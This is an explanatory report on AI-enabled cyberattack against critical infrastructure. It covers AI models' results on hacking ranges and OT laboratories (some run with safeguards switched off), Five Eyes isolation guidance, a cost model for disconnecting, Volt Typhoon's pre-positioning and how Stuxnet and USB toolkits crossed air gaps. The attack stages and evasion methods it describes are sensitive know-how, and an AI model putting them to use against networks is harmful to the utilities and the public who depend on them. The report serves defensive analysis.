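# Disconnection and hardening as state defences against AI-driven digital attack

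## What an AI-equipped attacker can do, and what disconnecting means

Power grids, banks, hospitals and ministries run on computers, and outsiders can reach many of them over networks that cross borders. States have used these networks for years to spy on one another and occasionally to cause damage. A shortage of skilled people limited such attacks, since a serious intrusion could occupy a team of experts for weeks. AI models can now do a good part of that work, and some states and companies have better models than others. An *AI lead* means having markedly more capable AI than one's rivals. The main questions are whether a state with a large lead could cripple or coerce another country by digital means alone, and whether the target could stop it by disconnecting.

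The second question has no single answer, because an attack takes time and much depends on when the plug comes out.

### An attack in stages

Security specialists think of a cyberattack as a chain of stages. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, written at Google DeepMind, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argued that evaluators should examine the whole chain because ad hoc tests leave gaps. Four stages are enough to show where the attacker needs a live connection.

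The first is finding a flaw, a mistake in software or its set-up that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The attacker then writes an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. The attacker can do all this work on their own copy of the software, so disconnecting the target does little to slow it. The exception is unusual or custom-built equipment, which the attacker may have to probe remotely to identify.

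Attackers usually enter a system over a network, for example through a public web server, a remote-access service or an email that an employee opens. Disconnecting the system closes these paths, but not those that run through people and physical objects, such as USB sticks.

Spreading means moving from the first machine to the ones that matter. The intruder looks around, collects passwords, and uses the result of each attempt to choose the next move. Good judgement matters most at this stage, which normally depends on a connection to the attacker. Ordinary malicious code can also spread unattended, but it then follows instructions its author fixed in advance.

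The last stage is the effect, such as stolen files, wiped disks or an open circuit breaker. An attacker needs a way to get stolen data out, but destruction doesn't require one, because a timer can set off code planted months earlier. States therefore practise *pre-positioning*, gaining hidden access to a target's systems in peacetime for use in a later conflict. A government that cuts its links on the first day of a war is too late to keep such code out, but it does stop the attacker from controlling the code over those links or seeing whether it worked.

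### The vocabulary of disconnecting

In a house with heating that the owner can set from a phone, the thermostat and the boiler's controller are *operational technology* (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical processes. At national scale, the term covers the systems that run power, water and pipelines. If the owner gives the heating its own wiring and hub, which nothing else in the house uses, that is *physical separation*, a standing arrangement in which a critical network shares no active equipment with other networks. If no cable or radio link joins the heating to the home wifi or to anything beyond it, there is an *air gap*, the absence of any network connection between a system and less trusted networks.

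*Isolation* means both disconnecting a system and the system's ability to keep working while disconnected. A homeowner can disconnect the heating by unplugging the router, but if the boiler needs an hourly signal from the manufacturer's server, it will not keep working. *Hardening* means changing a system to make it harder to break into or to limit the harm if someone does. Examples include replacing the factory password, installing an update, and fitting a mechanical cut-out that stops the boiler overheating regardless of the controller's commands. *Manual operation* means controlling equipment by hand, as when the homeowner goes to the cellar and turns the valve. For a country, it means running a service with people at the equipment and without networked control.

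### What AI could do by late 2026

The newest models look very strong at finding flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several zero-days that the older GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, some of them in widely used software and mobile systems. Turning a known flaw into a working exploit is a separate skill. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measured it with ExploitBench, a test in which the model must write a complete exploit for each vulnerability it is given. The test uses 41 flaws from the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, finished far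 behind them. It was still the best yet among models that anyone can download.

To test models on the middle stages of an attack, researchers build *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that the models can attack freely. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) has 15 real web applications and eight imitation company networks, and it scores breaking in separately from spreading. The best of the six systems in its first round, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, solved 16.1 percent of the break-in tasks and 31.7 percent of the tasks that started from a foothold inside. More specific hints raised these figures to 33.0 and 46.3 percent. The two sets of tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that in mid-2026 models still had more trouble breaking into a network than spreading through it.

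The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tracked AI models' hacking ability since 2023 and found rapid improvement. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", uses a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps across all ten. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reports that the model succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level tasks that each test a single hacking skill. No model could solve tasks at that level before April 2025.

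In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview, still under the same name, had then finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* attributes some of the public disagreement about the model to people having tested two versions of quite different strength. A government trying to gauge a rival's AI from published scores faces the same difficulty.

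Both results came from easy targets. The Last Ones has no defenders or defensive software, the model is not penalised for setting off alarms, and it begins with access to the network. AISI therefore built a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and had the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, review the design. The range simulates a company doing sensitive research, with separate account systems for its corporate, management and research networks, encrypted or signed internal traffic, protective software on its machines, and no deliberately planted way in. The model starts on an attacker's computer that can reach the network but has no passwords. It must obtain the scrambled form of the research network's administrator password, which gives control of the Windows machines there.

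AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models formed hypotheses about the services they encountered, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) puts its fastest run at 5 hours and 18 minutes, for about $50. At the median price, a thousand attempts would cost $168,000, a trivial sum for a state.

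*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the limits of this result. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, as a government with its own model presumably would. No person or AI watched the network or responded to the intrusion. One Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked recent updates. The network was small and had no real users. An error in the router's set-up also let the models fake connections from inside the network, so they could reach the protected inner services without first breaking into the outer machines. Zero Energy is therefore better evidence of how well AI models can spread through a network than of how well they can get into one. Still, specialists spent five months building and securing this network and left a hole in it, and few real operators take that much care.

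There is less evidence on the final stage, physical effect. AISI's "Cooling Tower" range simulates an attack on industrial controls, which has seven steps according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the attempt did not test what it could do with the controls. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. In October the consultancy Booz Allen reported faster work in its own isolated OT laboratory. AI models met every objective in eight scenarios, moved physical equipment, and took just over 16 minutes to get from a compromised perimeter to the control network (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*).

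The security company Frenos tested only planning, giving ten models information about industrial targets and asking for complete attack plans. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three models succeeded in roughly 90 percent of attempts, while three others that Frenos also placed at the frontier succeeded in between 17.9 and 31.9 percent. Frenos did not name the models, and both it and Booz Allen sell security services. Causing a blackout would also take more than a plan. But industrial equipment can react badly to unexpected traffic, so even a failed attack may interrupt a service.

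Outside the laboratory, the change looks more modest so far. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, and that none of the weaknesses involved was new. In *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), the agency's head, Richard Horne, attributes the danger to old weaknesses that attackers can now find and use on a vast scale. Much ageing equipment in power and water systems has such weaknesses. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC expects that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in this technology across critical national infrastructure. These reports describe criminals and states using widely available tools, so they provide little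 evidence of what a government with the best models might be holding back for a war.

### How long a lead lasts, and whether it could decide a conflict

In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a leading model could complete reliably had been doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, found that the best freely downloadable models matched closed ones released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On the February trend, a lag of 4 to 7 months means that open models can handle tasks about a third to a half as long as the leading closed models can. The lag can matter more than that ratio suggests, because in Zero Energy an older model failed every time and its successors always succeeded. AISI also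 cautions that open models may not reproduce the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly every intellectual task, would gain something close to a monopoly on strategic power, because such a system would speed up every other kind of military innovation. They treat cyber weapons as one of several routes to that power. They also expect rivals to sabotage the leader's AI projects before it gets that far, by hacking if possible, so cyberattack would help the weaker side too.

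Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, reaches a similar conclusion while relying very little on hacking. The paper argues that nuclear deterrence has held because a disarming first strike costs too much. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, it is uneconomic to defend against the missiles that survive the strike. AI that automates engineering might cut the cost of the interceptor to $100,000 and make it affordable to track submarines from space, perhaps by the mid-2030s. Pimpale thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack a rival's launch-on-warning system outright, though an attacker might use flaws discovered by AI to confuse or delay it. Disconnecting its systems would not protect a country from this threat, because it comes from satellites and interceptors.

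In a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani doubt that AI will let any state escape nuclear deterrence, partly because more intelligence does not remove certain physical limits. A disarming attack must work almost perfectly the first time, against forces that the defender has hidden and can keep improving. A leader who attacks without being sure of the result risks losing cities.

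Their argument is persuasive about disarming a nuclear power, but that is only one case. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and even those that do would hardly use them over a week without card payments. An AI lead in hacking would matter most for coercion at that level, where a government's decisions about its connections also make a difference. To coerce a government, the attacker has to show that the threat is real and be able to call it off. It can do neither with code left behind in a network that has since been disconnected.

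## Separating critical systems from other networks

A government worried about digital coercion would start with the domestic systems whose failure would hurt people within days. Private companies run many of these systems, so the government would also need to prepare them to disconnect. The countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) now share a procedure for this called CI (critical infrastructure) Fortify. It began with *CI Fortify*, guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, published in October 2025. America's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched its own programme in May 2026 and, as Cybersecurity Dive reported, modelled it on the Australian advice. The most detailed document is ASD's *CI Fortify* (2026), a technical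 guide that the five countries' cyber agencies and the FBI issued jointly on 28 July.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems*, which announced the joint guide, lists advanced AI among the factors making attackers more capable. The isolation steps would be the same against any remote attacker. CISA assumes that in a conflict, telecommunications, internet links and suppliers will be unreliable, and intruders will already have some access to the control network.

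### What has to keep running

The operator first lists its vital systems, the smallest set of computers and networks that can deliver the critical service. ASD defines a critical service as one that Australians need to survive, or that supports national security and economic stability. A water company's list would include the pumps, the chlorine dosing equipment and their controllers, but not the billing system or the website. To draw up the list, the company needs an accurate inventory of its control equipment, showing what each device does, where it is and what it relies on.

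The operator then names its critical customers, such as military sites and emergency services, and sets a delivery target for them in physical units, for example megawatts of power or gallons of water a day. The target determines how much equipment belongs on the list. If a power company normally supplies 1,000 megawatts but its critical customers need only 300, it may be able to leave some substations out of the plan and concentrate its staff and spare parts on the rest. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, told reporters that energy and transport operators can favour one customer over another when capacity is short, but that the water sector isn't designed to work that way.

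The company also groups machines that are equally important and face similar threats, so that it can put barriers between the groups. Then it maps every connection to the vital systems. The joint guide lists the usual ones: office networks, remote access for equipment suppliers and contractors, the internet, cloud services, and links to other utilities and to the organisations that schedule supply. For each connection, the company records who owns it, what information it carries and how long the service can run without it. It also notes where vital traffic crosses equipment owned by others, such as a telephone company's network or a satellite. The company has to update the map whenever equipment changes, because nobody will cut a connection that is missing from it.

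### Why separation has to come first

A company can disconnect its control network at any moment by pulling out a cable, but keeping the service running afterwards is much harder. In 2021 criminals broke into the office systems of Colonial Pipeline, which runs the largest refined-fuel pipeline in the United States. The company shut down all 8,850 kilometres of the pipeline as a precaution, and the East Coast had fuel shortages for a week. The shutdown may well have protected the controls, but it disrupted drivers' fuel supply much as an attack on the controls would have.

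Physical separation makes it possible to disconnect without such an outage. If a single network switch in a substation carries both office email and commands to the circuit breakers, turning it off stops the commands too, while an intruder in the office network may be able to reprogram it if it stays on. With separate switches and cables, staff can cut off the office while the breakers keep receiving commands. ASD therefore treats separation as a precondition for isolation. Under its standard, vital and non-vital networks may not share any switch, router, repeater or computer, and nobody should be able to control the backup generators from a less critical network.

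An *isolation point* is a place where the operator has prepared to break a connection. The most important ones lie between the control network and everything else. Others belong inside the control network, where they can confine an intruder to one part of it and make removal quicker.

Even with separate cables, a control network may still rely on services that run elsewhere in the company. The joint guide names several:

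- **Identity.** If a server in the head office checks everyone's password, control room staff may be unable to log in after the cut.
- **Names.** Programs often find other machines by looking up their names in the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that turns names into numerical addresses. If the company's only directory is on the office network, equipment on the same desk may be unable to find its neighbour.
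- **Time.** Many control networks take the time from an office server or the internet. Once they lose it, their clocks drift apart, which confuses event logs and any equipment that compares measurements taken at the same instant.
- **Storage and computing.** The control software may run on a machine that also hosts office programs, or keep its settings and backups on a shared disk.

Some of these fail at once and others only after days, because computers often store recent logins and addresses for a while. A company that disconnects its control network for an hour without problems has therefore learned little about how it would cope with a month of isolation. ASD also warns against testing one system at a time, which may miss dependencies between systems, and recommends periodically isolating all of them together.

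Operators also depend on equipment suppliers, which often monitor and repair machines remotely. Some software has to contact the supplier's server to confirm its licence. CISA has asked suppliers to identify anything that would block isolation or recovery, including terms in their contracts and licences, according to TechInformed. A customer can't easily remove these obstacles alone, least of all during a crisis, when utilities across the country will be competing for the same engineers, fuel and chemicals.

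### Links that have to stay open

The vital sites of a power grid or railway are spread across a whole country and need to communicate with one another even when they are disconnected from all other networks. Some information may also have to leave the control network during a crisis. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes several ways to provide these links.

| Method | How it keeps vital traffic apart | Main weakness |
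|---|---|---|
| Dedicated fibre | Its own pair of glass strands, or its own wavelength of light, carries vital traffic and nothing else | The operator needs control of a cable along the whole route |
| Encrypted carrier link | A telecoms company carries the traffic, which the operator's own device scrambles first | The carrier's network can fail, and the scrambling device faces a hostile network |
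| Data diode | Hardware lets data pass in one direction only | It breaks software that waits for a reply |
| Virtual local area network (VLAN) | Labels on the traffic divide one set of equipment into several virtual networks | Anyone who gains control of the equipment can change the settings |

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) calls VLANs and similar settings "minimally effective" and accepts them only until the operator builds something better. It tells operators to treat any telecoms company's network as potentially hostile and to encrypt traffic with a dedicated device, never with the encryption built into control equipment.

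This ranking matters more when the attacker has better AI. A model that is very good at finding software mistakes will have more to exploit in a VLAN or an encryption device than in a physically separate cable. A single router error weakened the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy range, and a utility has thousands of such settings to get right.

Data diodes can point either way, depending on what the owner wants to prevent. An outward-pointing diode lets a power station publish its meter readings while blocking any commands from coming back along the same path. An inward-pointing diode lets a ministry receive files while stopping secrets from leaving by that route. Singapore's rules for its 11 critical sectors reflect a concern about leaks. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Press Statement on the Government Lifting the Pause on New ICT Systems* lists three options in order of preference: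 removing all connections to unsecured outside networks; using a one-way gateway to prevent leaks where there are strong reasons to keep a connection; and installing a secured gateway if traffic must flow both ways. A state preparing for sabotage would worry more about incoming traffic.

### A plan in five steps

Cutting every connection at once is expensive, so the joint guide recommends a graduated plan that ends with total isolation of the vital systems. The guide's example is a fictitious electricity transmission company, which moves power over long distances between generators and local networks. The company has office systems, staff at home and on site, an energy management system that supervises the grid, and controls and safety equipment in its substations. It also exchanges data with neighbouring grid companies and with the independent system operator, which balances supply and demand.

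The company first stops staff who work from home from reaching the control systems. They normally connect through an intermediate computer on the office side, and an attacker with a stolen password could do the same. Engineers now have to come in to work, which is inconvenient but poses little threat to the supply. The company then blocks remote access from its own premises too, so an engineer at an office desk has to walk or drive to the control room.

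At the third step, the company cuts every connection between its office and control networks. People then have to carry readings to the business systems and maintenance orders back the other way. At the fourth step, the company removes the less important links to other companies' control systems, and at the fifth it removes the rest. It can then no longer exchange data automatically with the system operator, so staff on both sides have to coordinate by some other means, such as a telephone line they have tested beforehand.

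The early steps cause little disruption and close the paths that outsiders most often use, while the last ones disrupt the grid. ASD tells companies to decide in advance what will trigger each step, and to keep a paper copy of the plan. Staff also have to check that the networks are separated and stay that way. They can inspect the routing tables that routers use to direct traffic, and set up tools that regularly test for connections between the office and control networks in both directions. If a test message gets through, somebody has left a connection in place or made a new one.

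The plan also needs a duration. Australia's target is to keep critical services running through three months of isolation, while the American target is "weeks to months". Neither agency published a calculation behind its figure, but a fixed number is easier to plan for. A company can work out how much fuel and how many spare parts and trained staff it needs for three months, and an inspector can check. Under the American wording, a company that could last three weeks and one that could last six months would both meet the target. The difference matters because an attacker trying to coerce a government could outlast a defender that can hold out for only three weeks.

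CISA has begun pilot assessments of individual operators, relying on its regional offices. Those offices have lost many staff to layoffs, retirements and forced relocations, although the agency now has permission to hire 329 people. The programme isn't binding, but the law firm Crowell & Moring predicts in a note to clients, *CISA’s “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), that it will still count in later lawsuits, insurance disputes and regulatory examinations.

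### When to disconnect

The agencies leave the triggers to each operator. A simple way to set them is to compare what a day of isolation costs with what it can be expected to save. Let *p* be the probability that an attack comes that day, *a* the share of the loss that isolation would avoid, *L* the loss from an attack, and *c* the cost of a day's isolation. The operator should disconnect when

*p* × *a* × *L* > *c*.

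Suppose an attack on a hypothetical power company would cost the country $2 billion. Isolation would avoid 60 percent of that loss but cost $3 million a day, so it is worth the cost only when the probability of an attack exceeds 0.25 percent a day (3 million ÷ (0.6 × 2 billion)). In quiet times the daily probability might be 0.01 percent. A day of isolation would then save $120,000 on average, far less than it costs, so the company stays connected. If a crisis raises the probability to 1 percent, the expected saving is $12 million a day and the company should disconnect.

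At the threshold daily risk of 0.25 percent, the chance of an attack over three months is about 20 percent, so this company should disconnect even when an attack that season is unlikely. Waiting until an attack looks probable means waiting too long. But a government that follows the rule will usually find that no attack came, which makes the disconnection hard to defend to the voters who paid for it.

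The same calculation applies to each step of a graduated plan. Suppose that blocking home workers costs this company $50,000 a day and avoids 20 percent of the loss by itself. This step is worth its cost once the daily probability passes 0.0125 percent, or one in 8,000. The other four steps together cost $2.95 million a day and avoid a further 40 percent of the loss, so they are worth their cost only above about 0.37 percent. On these figures, the company should take the first step at the first sign of trouble and might reasonably leave it in place for years.

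The result also depends on whose losses are counted. If the company would lose only $150 million and its customers would bear the rest, the full cut wouldn't be worth its cost to the company until the daily probability reached 3.3 percent. Left to themselves, private operators will tend to disconnect later than is best for the country, which is a reason for the government to make the decision or share the cost.

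### Intruders who are already inside

The rule assumes that the operator sees the danger rising and disconnects before the attacker gets in. That assumption fails if the attacker has gained access in advance, which is known as pre-positioning. The best-documented case is that of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to the Chinese state. In CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, published in February 2024, American agencies reported finding the group in the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, in some cases with access going back at least five years. The group's targets and behaviour didn't fit ordinary spying, so the agencies concluded with high confidence that it was preparing to disrupt equipment in a crisis.

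The group typically enters through a flaw in a device that faces the internet, such as a firewall. It looks for an administrator's password and uses it to reach the domain controller, the server that manages accounts on a Windows network. There it copies the whole database of accounts and scrambled passwords, and it probably cracks the passwords later on its own machines. After that it does little except return occasionally to check that it still has access. In one organisation it probably copied the database from three domain controllers over four years. If the control systems share accounts with the office network, the group can use the stolen passwords to enter them too, so the identity service that would make isolation fail also gives the attacker a way in.

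Evidence that the group could cause a blackout is thinner. CISA found it mostly in office networks, and described one confirmed case in which it had moved into a control system and could have reached a second. The group remains active. Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network*, reported in October on work by Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecoms company Lumen, which has notified hundreds of victims, including water, energy, rail and emergency services organisations. The group hides its origin by passing its traffic through a chain of hacked routers and other devices, and it can build a new chain in under two minutes, so blocking the addresses an attack comes from is little use. It came to rely more on these short-lived chains after American authorities disrupted one of its earlier relay networks in early 2024. Bamber and Shelley (2026), in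 *Major Cyber Incident*, link the campaign to a possible conflict over Taiwan.

Such an intruder lowers the value of disconnecting late. Suppose there is an even chance that someone has already planted code that will act on a timer in the invented power company's control network. If the code is there, isolation avoids only 10 percent of the loss instead of 60. The average falls to 35 percent, and the break-even probability rises from 0.25 to about 0.43 percent a day. Under the rule, the company should now wait longer because it may already have an intruder, and the extra days give that intruder more time to prepare. The arithmetic is correct for a single day, but it leaves out what the company would have gained by separating its networks earlier, before anyone got in.

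Disconnecting a system after an intruder has got in can also leave the malicious code inside while shutting out people who might have found it. ASD warns that isolated systems miss security updates and are harder to monitor from outside. Its original guidance therefore combines isolation with the ability to rebuild every vital system from clean offline copies, in case malicious code was already present when the system was isolated.

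How bad this is depends on what the intruder has left behind. Volt Typhoon rarely plants malicious programs. Its operators type commands by hand, use the tools already on the machines and log in with stolen passwords. These methods are hard to detect, but they require a connection. A stolen password is useless once nobody outside can reach the login screen, so even a late cut would badly disrupt this group's plans. An attacker who expected the cut would instead plant code that can act alone, accepting a higher risk of discovery.

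The other difficulty is speed, because the rule works in days and the AI models in Booz Allen's laboratory needed only minutes to reach the control network. A company that needs an afternoon to find the right executive will disconnect too late. It can instead act on political warning signs, before there is technical evidence of an attack, or allow a duty engineer or an automatic system to disconnect it. But an attacker can trigger an automatic disconnection deliberately. If a suspicious login is enough to make the invented company isolate itself for a day, the attacker can use one to cost it $3 million.

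An order to isolate could also set off an attack. If Volt Typhoon's controllers saw American utilities starting to disconnect, they would have to use their access within hours or lose it. Frequent full-scale tests would reduce this risk, because an outsider watching the links go down could not be sure whether it was another drill.

All of this favours separating critical systems in peacetime. A separated network is harder to infiltrate and quicker to disconnect completely. But operators then have to live with the drawbacks of separation every day, without a crisis to justify them.

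### Singapore and South Korea

Singapore has tried this across its government. In 2016 it announced that it would cut about 100,000 government work computers off from the internet by May 2017 (Fortune, 2016). Staff who needed the web had to use a separate laptop or their own devices. The policy, known as internet surfing separation, is milder than an air gap. It blocks attacks through web pages and downloads, which attackers often use to compromise an employee's computer and enter the network.

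The separation did not cover public hospitals. In August 2017, a few months after the deadline, an attacker got into the network of SingHealth, Singapore's largest public healthcare group, probably through a deceptive email, according to SecurityBrief Asia. The intruder moved from an ordinary workstation to the patient database and by July 2018 had copied the personal details of 1.5 million people, along with records of the medicines given to 160,000 of them. According to the Ministry of Health's *Cyberattack on SingHealth's IT System* (2018), administrators noticed and blocked unusual activity on 4 July, confirmed on 10 July that it was an attack, and after further malicious activity cut the hospitals' staff computers off from the web on 19 July. That was 15 days after the first alarm and 11 months after the intruder got in.

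Teo (2018), in *Speech by Deputy Prime Minister Teo Chee Hean*, said that the government "could and should" have separated the hospitals' systems earlier, and that this would have disrupted the attack. He was probably right, since the intruder needed the internet to get in and to send the data to servers abroad. Investigators detected nothing suspicious after 20 July, but this may not be due to separation, because the response team was also changing passwords and cleaning servers at the time. The official inquiry found weak passwords, poorly secured servers and staff who failed to act on warnings, and fixing any one of these problems might have stopped the theft. Disconnection is also less effective against sabotage than against theft.

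The health ministry had considered separation before the attack but hesitated because its hospitals used the internet for so much. When it went ahead, the problems it had feared appeared. Doctors had trouble receiving laboratory reports and had to look things up on a second computer, so patients waited longer. Some hospitals without their own neurologists had been using internet video calls to have specialists assess suspected stroke patients, whose treatment is urgent. The separation disrupted the calls, and engineers had to provide a dedicated line. Staff found solutions to most of these problems, but only after the cut, working nights and weekends while the hospitals were treating patients. A test beforehand would have revealed many of these problems.

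By January 2019, Singapore's Ministry of Health was looking for a compromise, and its *Ministerial Statement on the Committee of Inquiry into the Cyber-Attack* (2019) proposed three levels of internet access. Some administrative staff would have none, and most employees would use a separate device to go online. Staff who needed the internet and internal systems at once, such as doctors checking a rare toxin against a patient's record, might get a "virtual browser". This opens web pages on a guarded server and sends the user only a picture of them. The minister compared it to a decontamination room where someone opens a letter and photographs it for the recipient.

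The rest of the government moved the same way. *Secure Internet Surfing*, from GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's public digital services, calls the 2016 separation a last resort that had held back productivity. It describes the remote browsing system GovTech built so that officials could use the web from their work computers again. The new system keeps most of the protection against ordinary malicious web pages. But it replaces the gap between those computers and the internet with software, so against an attacker with a large AI lead, its safety depends on that software having no flaw the attacker can find.

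South Korea went further but has also pulled back. In March 2013 malicious code wiped tens of thousands of computers at its banks and broadcasters, and financial regulators then required firms to separate their internal networks from the internet. Government bodies had been doing the same since the 2000s. The separation was not always complete. In 2016 intruders reached the military's internal network because a data centre had left it connected to the internet. Routine checks for stray connections are meant to catch such mistakes.

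The pressure to loosen the rules came largely from cloud computing and AI, which firms mostly buy as services over the internet. In August 2024 South Korea's Financial Services Commission announced that it would relax separation in stages, beginning with exemptions that let financial firms use generative AI. The National Intelligence Service has been replacing blanket separation in government with a scheme that grades systems as confidential, sensitive or open and sets controls to match. For a country that is behind in AI, separation is a greater disadvantage than it was in 2013, because a bank or ministry that cuts itself off also loses the foreign models that could help it find flaws in its own systems.

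## How attacks cross an air gap, and what a smarter attacker gains

Even a network with no outside connections relies on staff to carry in software updates, suppliers to deliver equipment, and engineers to visit for repairs. Attackers have four known ways of exploiting this. The most common is removable media, such as USB sticks and disks, which people use to carry data between computers. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with a product before the customer receives it. Insiders can let an attacker in, knowingly or because someone has deceived them. The fourth is a covert channel, which carries data secretly through something not meant for communication, such as radio leakage or sound.

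### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a malicious program that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, whose control systems had no connection to the internet. Security researchers discovered it in 2010, and in 2012 David Sanger of *The New York Times* traced it to the United States and Israel. The plant used thousands of centrifuges, whose fragile rotors normally spun at 63,000 revolutions per minute.

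Langner (2013) concludes in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that the attackers avoided the plant's own defences by infecting its contractors, whose security was weaker. An industrial controller has no screen or keyboard, so an engineer has to plug in a computer to program it. The contractors' engineers brought their laptops and USB sticks to the site and unknowingly carried the malware past the guards.

The earliest known version of Stuxnet, from 2007 or before, could not spread by itself, so somebody had to install it on an engineer's computer or get the engineer to open an infected file. An insider may have helped. *Dutch National Sabotaged Nuclear Facility in Iran* (Aksunger, 2024) reports that the newspaper *de Volkskrant* identified an engineer whom Dutch intelligence had recruited in 2005 and who installed equipment containing Stuxnet at Natanz in 2007. This is the newspaper's finding, not an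 official one. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *The Stuxnet Operation* describes the dispute that followed over how much the Dutch services knew.

A later version of Stuxnet copied itself across local networks and onto USB sticks. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* reports that it exploited four Windows flaws that Microsoft had not yet fixed. Symantec traced 12,000 infections to ten initial ones, at five organisations with a presence in Iran, between June 2009 and May 2010. By late September 2010, about 100,000 computers were infected, roughly 60 percent of them in Iran.

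Stuxnet's makers could not count on a connection to the key computers, so they built every sabotage function into the program. Langner describes two attacks. One closed valves so that gas pressure rose inside the centrifuges. It also recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop, so that operators would see nothing wrong and automatic alarms would not go off. The other attack, introduced in 2009, sped the rotors up to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes. About a month later, it slowed them almost to a stop and then sped them up again.

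The damage was probably modest. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, found that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, out of a peak of 8,692 installed. They consider Stuxnet a reasonable but not certain explanation, because up to 10 percent of these centrifuges failed in a normal year and faulty parts could have added to the losses. The plant's output of enriched uranium rose in the same months. Langner believes the attackers wanted to wear the centrifuges out without revealing themselves, and estimates that they set Iran's programme back by two years.

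In August 2010 Iran's national telecoms provider blocked the servers that the attackers used to monitor and update Stuxnet, but the copies on the controllers kept running. According to Langner, the attackers had never had a way to switch those copies off. Without one, they could use Stuxnet for sabotage but not for coercion.

Symantec estimated that Stuxnet may have taken five to ten core developers six months, not counting testers and managers. Langner adds that the attackers must have tested it on working centrifuges filled with uranium hexafluoride, the gas that Natanz enriches. An AI model could now do much of the developers' work, but somebody would still have to build the test rig and obtain the plant's design. In the last step, Stuxnet misused ordinary features of the plant's controllers, which required knowing how the plant worked. It exploited no unknown flaws in them, so finding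 software flaws would not have helped with this step.

This protects an unusual plant better than it protects a power company. Langner points out that power stations and substations use standard designs, with controllers from a few suppliers. An attacker can buy the same equipment, rehearse an attack on it and then use that attack against many sites.

### USB sticks since Stuxnet

The security company ESET (2021) compared the 17 toolkits then known to attack isolated networks. All of them used USB drives to carry data across the gap, and all targeted Windows computers. They were built for spying, although at least one could also cause sabotage. Most first infected an online computer. When someone plugged a USB stick into it, the malicious code copied itself onto the stick and later ran on the isolated side. Stolen files travelled back the same way. In a few cases there was no online computer,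 and the attackers seem to have had a helper on site.

About half of the toolkits could only send data out. They carried out a list of tasks that the attackers could not change once the code was inside. Most of the others accepted only a few simple commands, such as stealing files whose names matched a pattern.

The review can only cover attacks that somebody found. Isolated computers do not send reports to security companies, and several of the toolkits ran for years before anyone exposed them. *Китайские хакеры 10 лет шпионили внутри изолированной сети* (Antipov, 2026) describes a case, investigated by the security firm Sygnia, in which Chinese hackers spied inside an isolated network for ten years.

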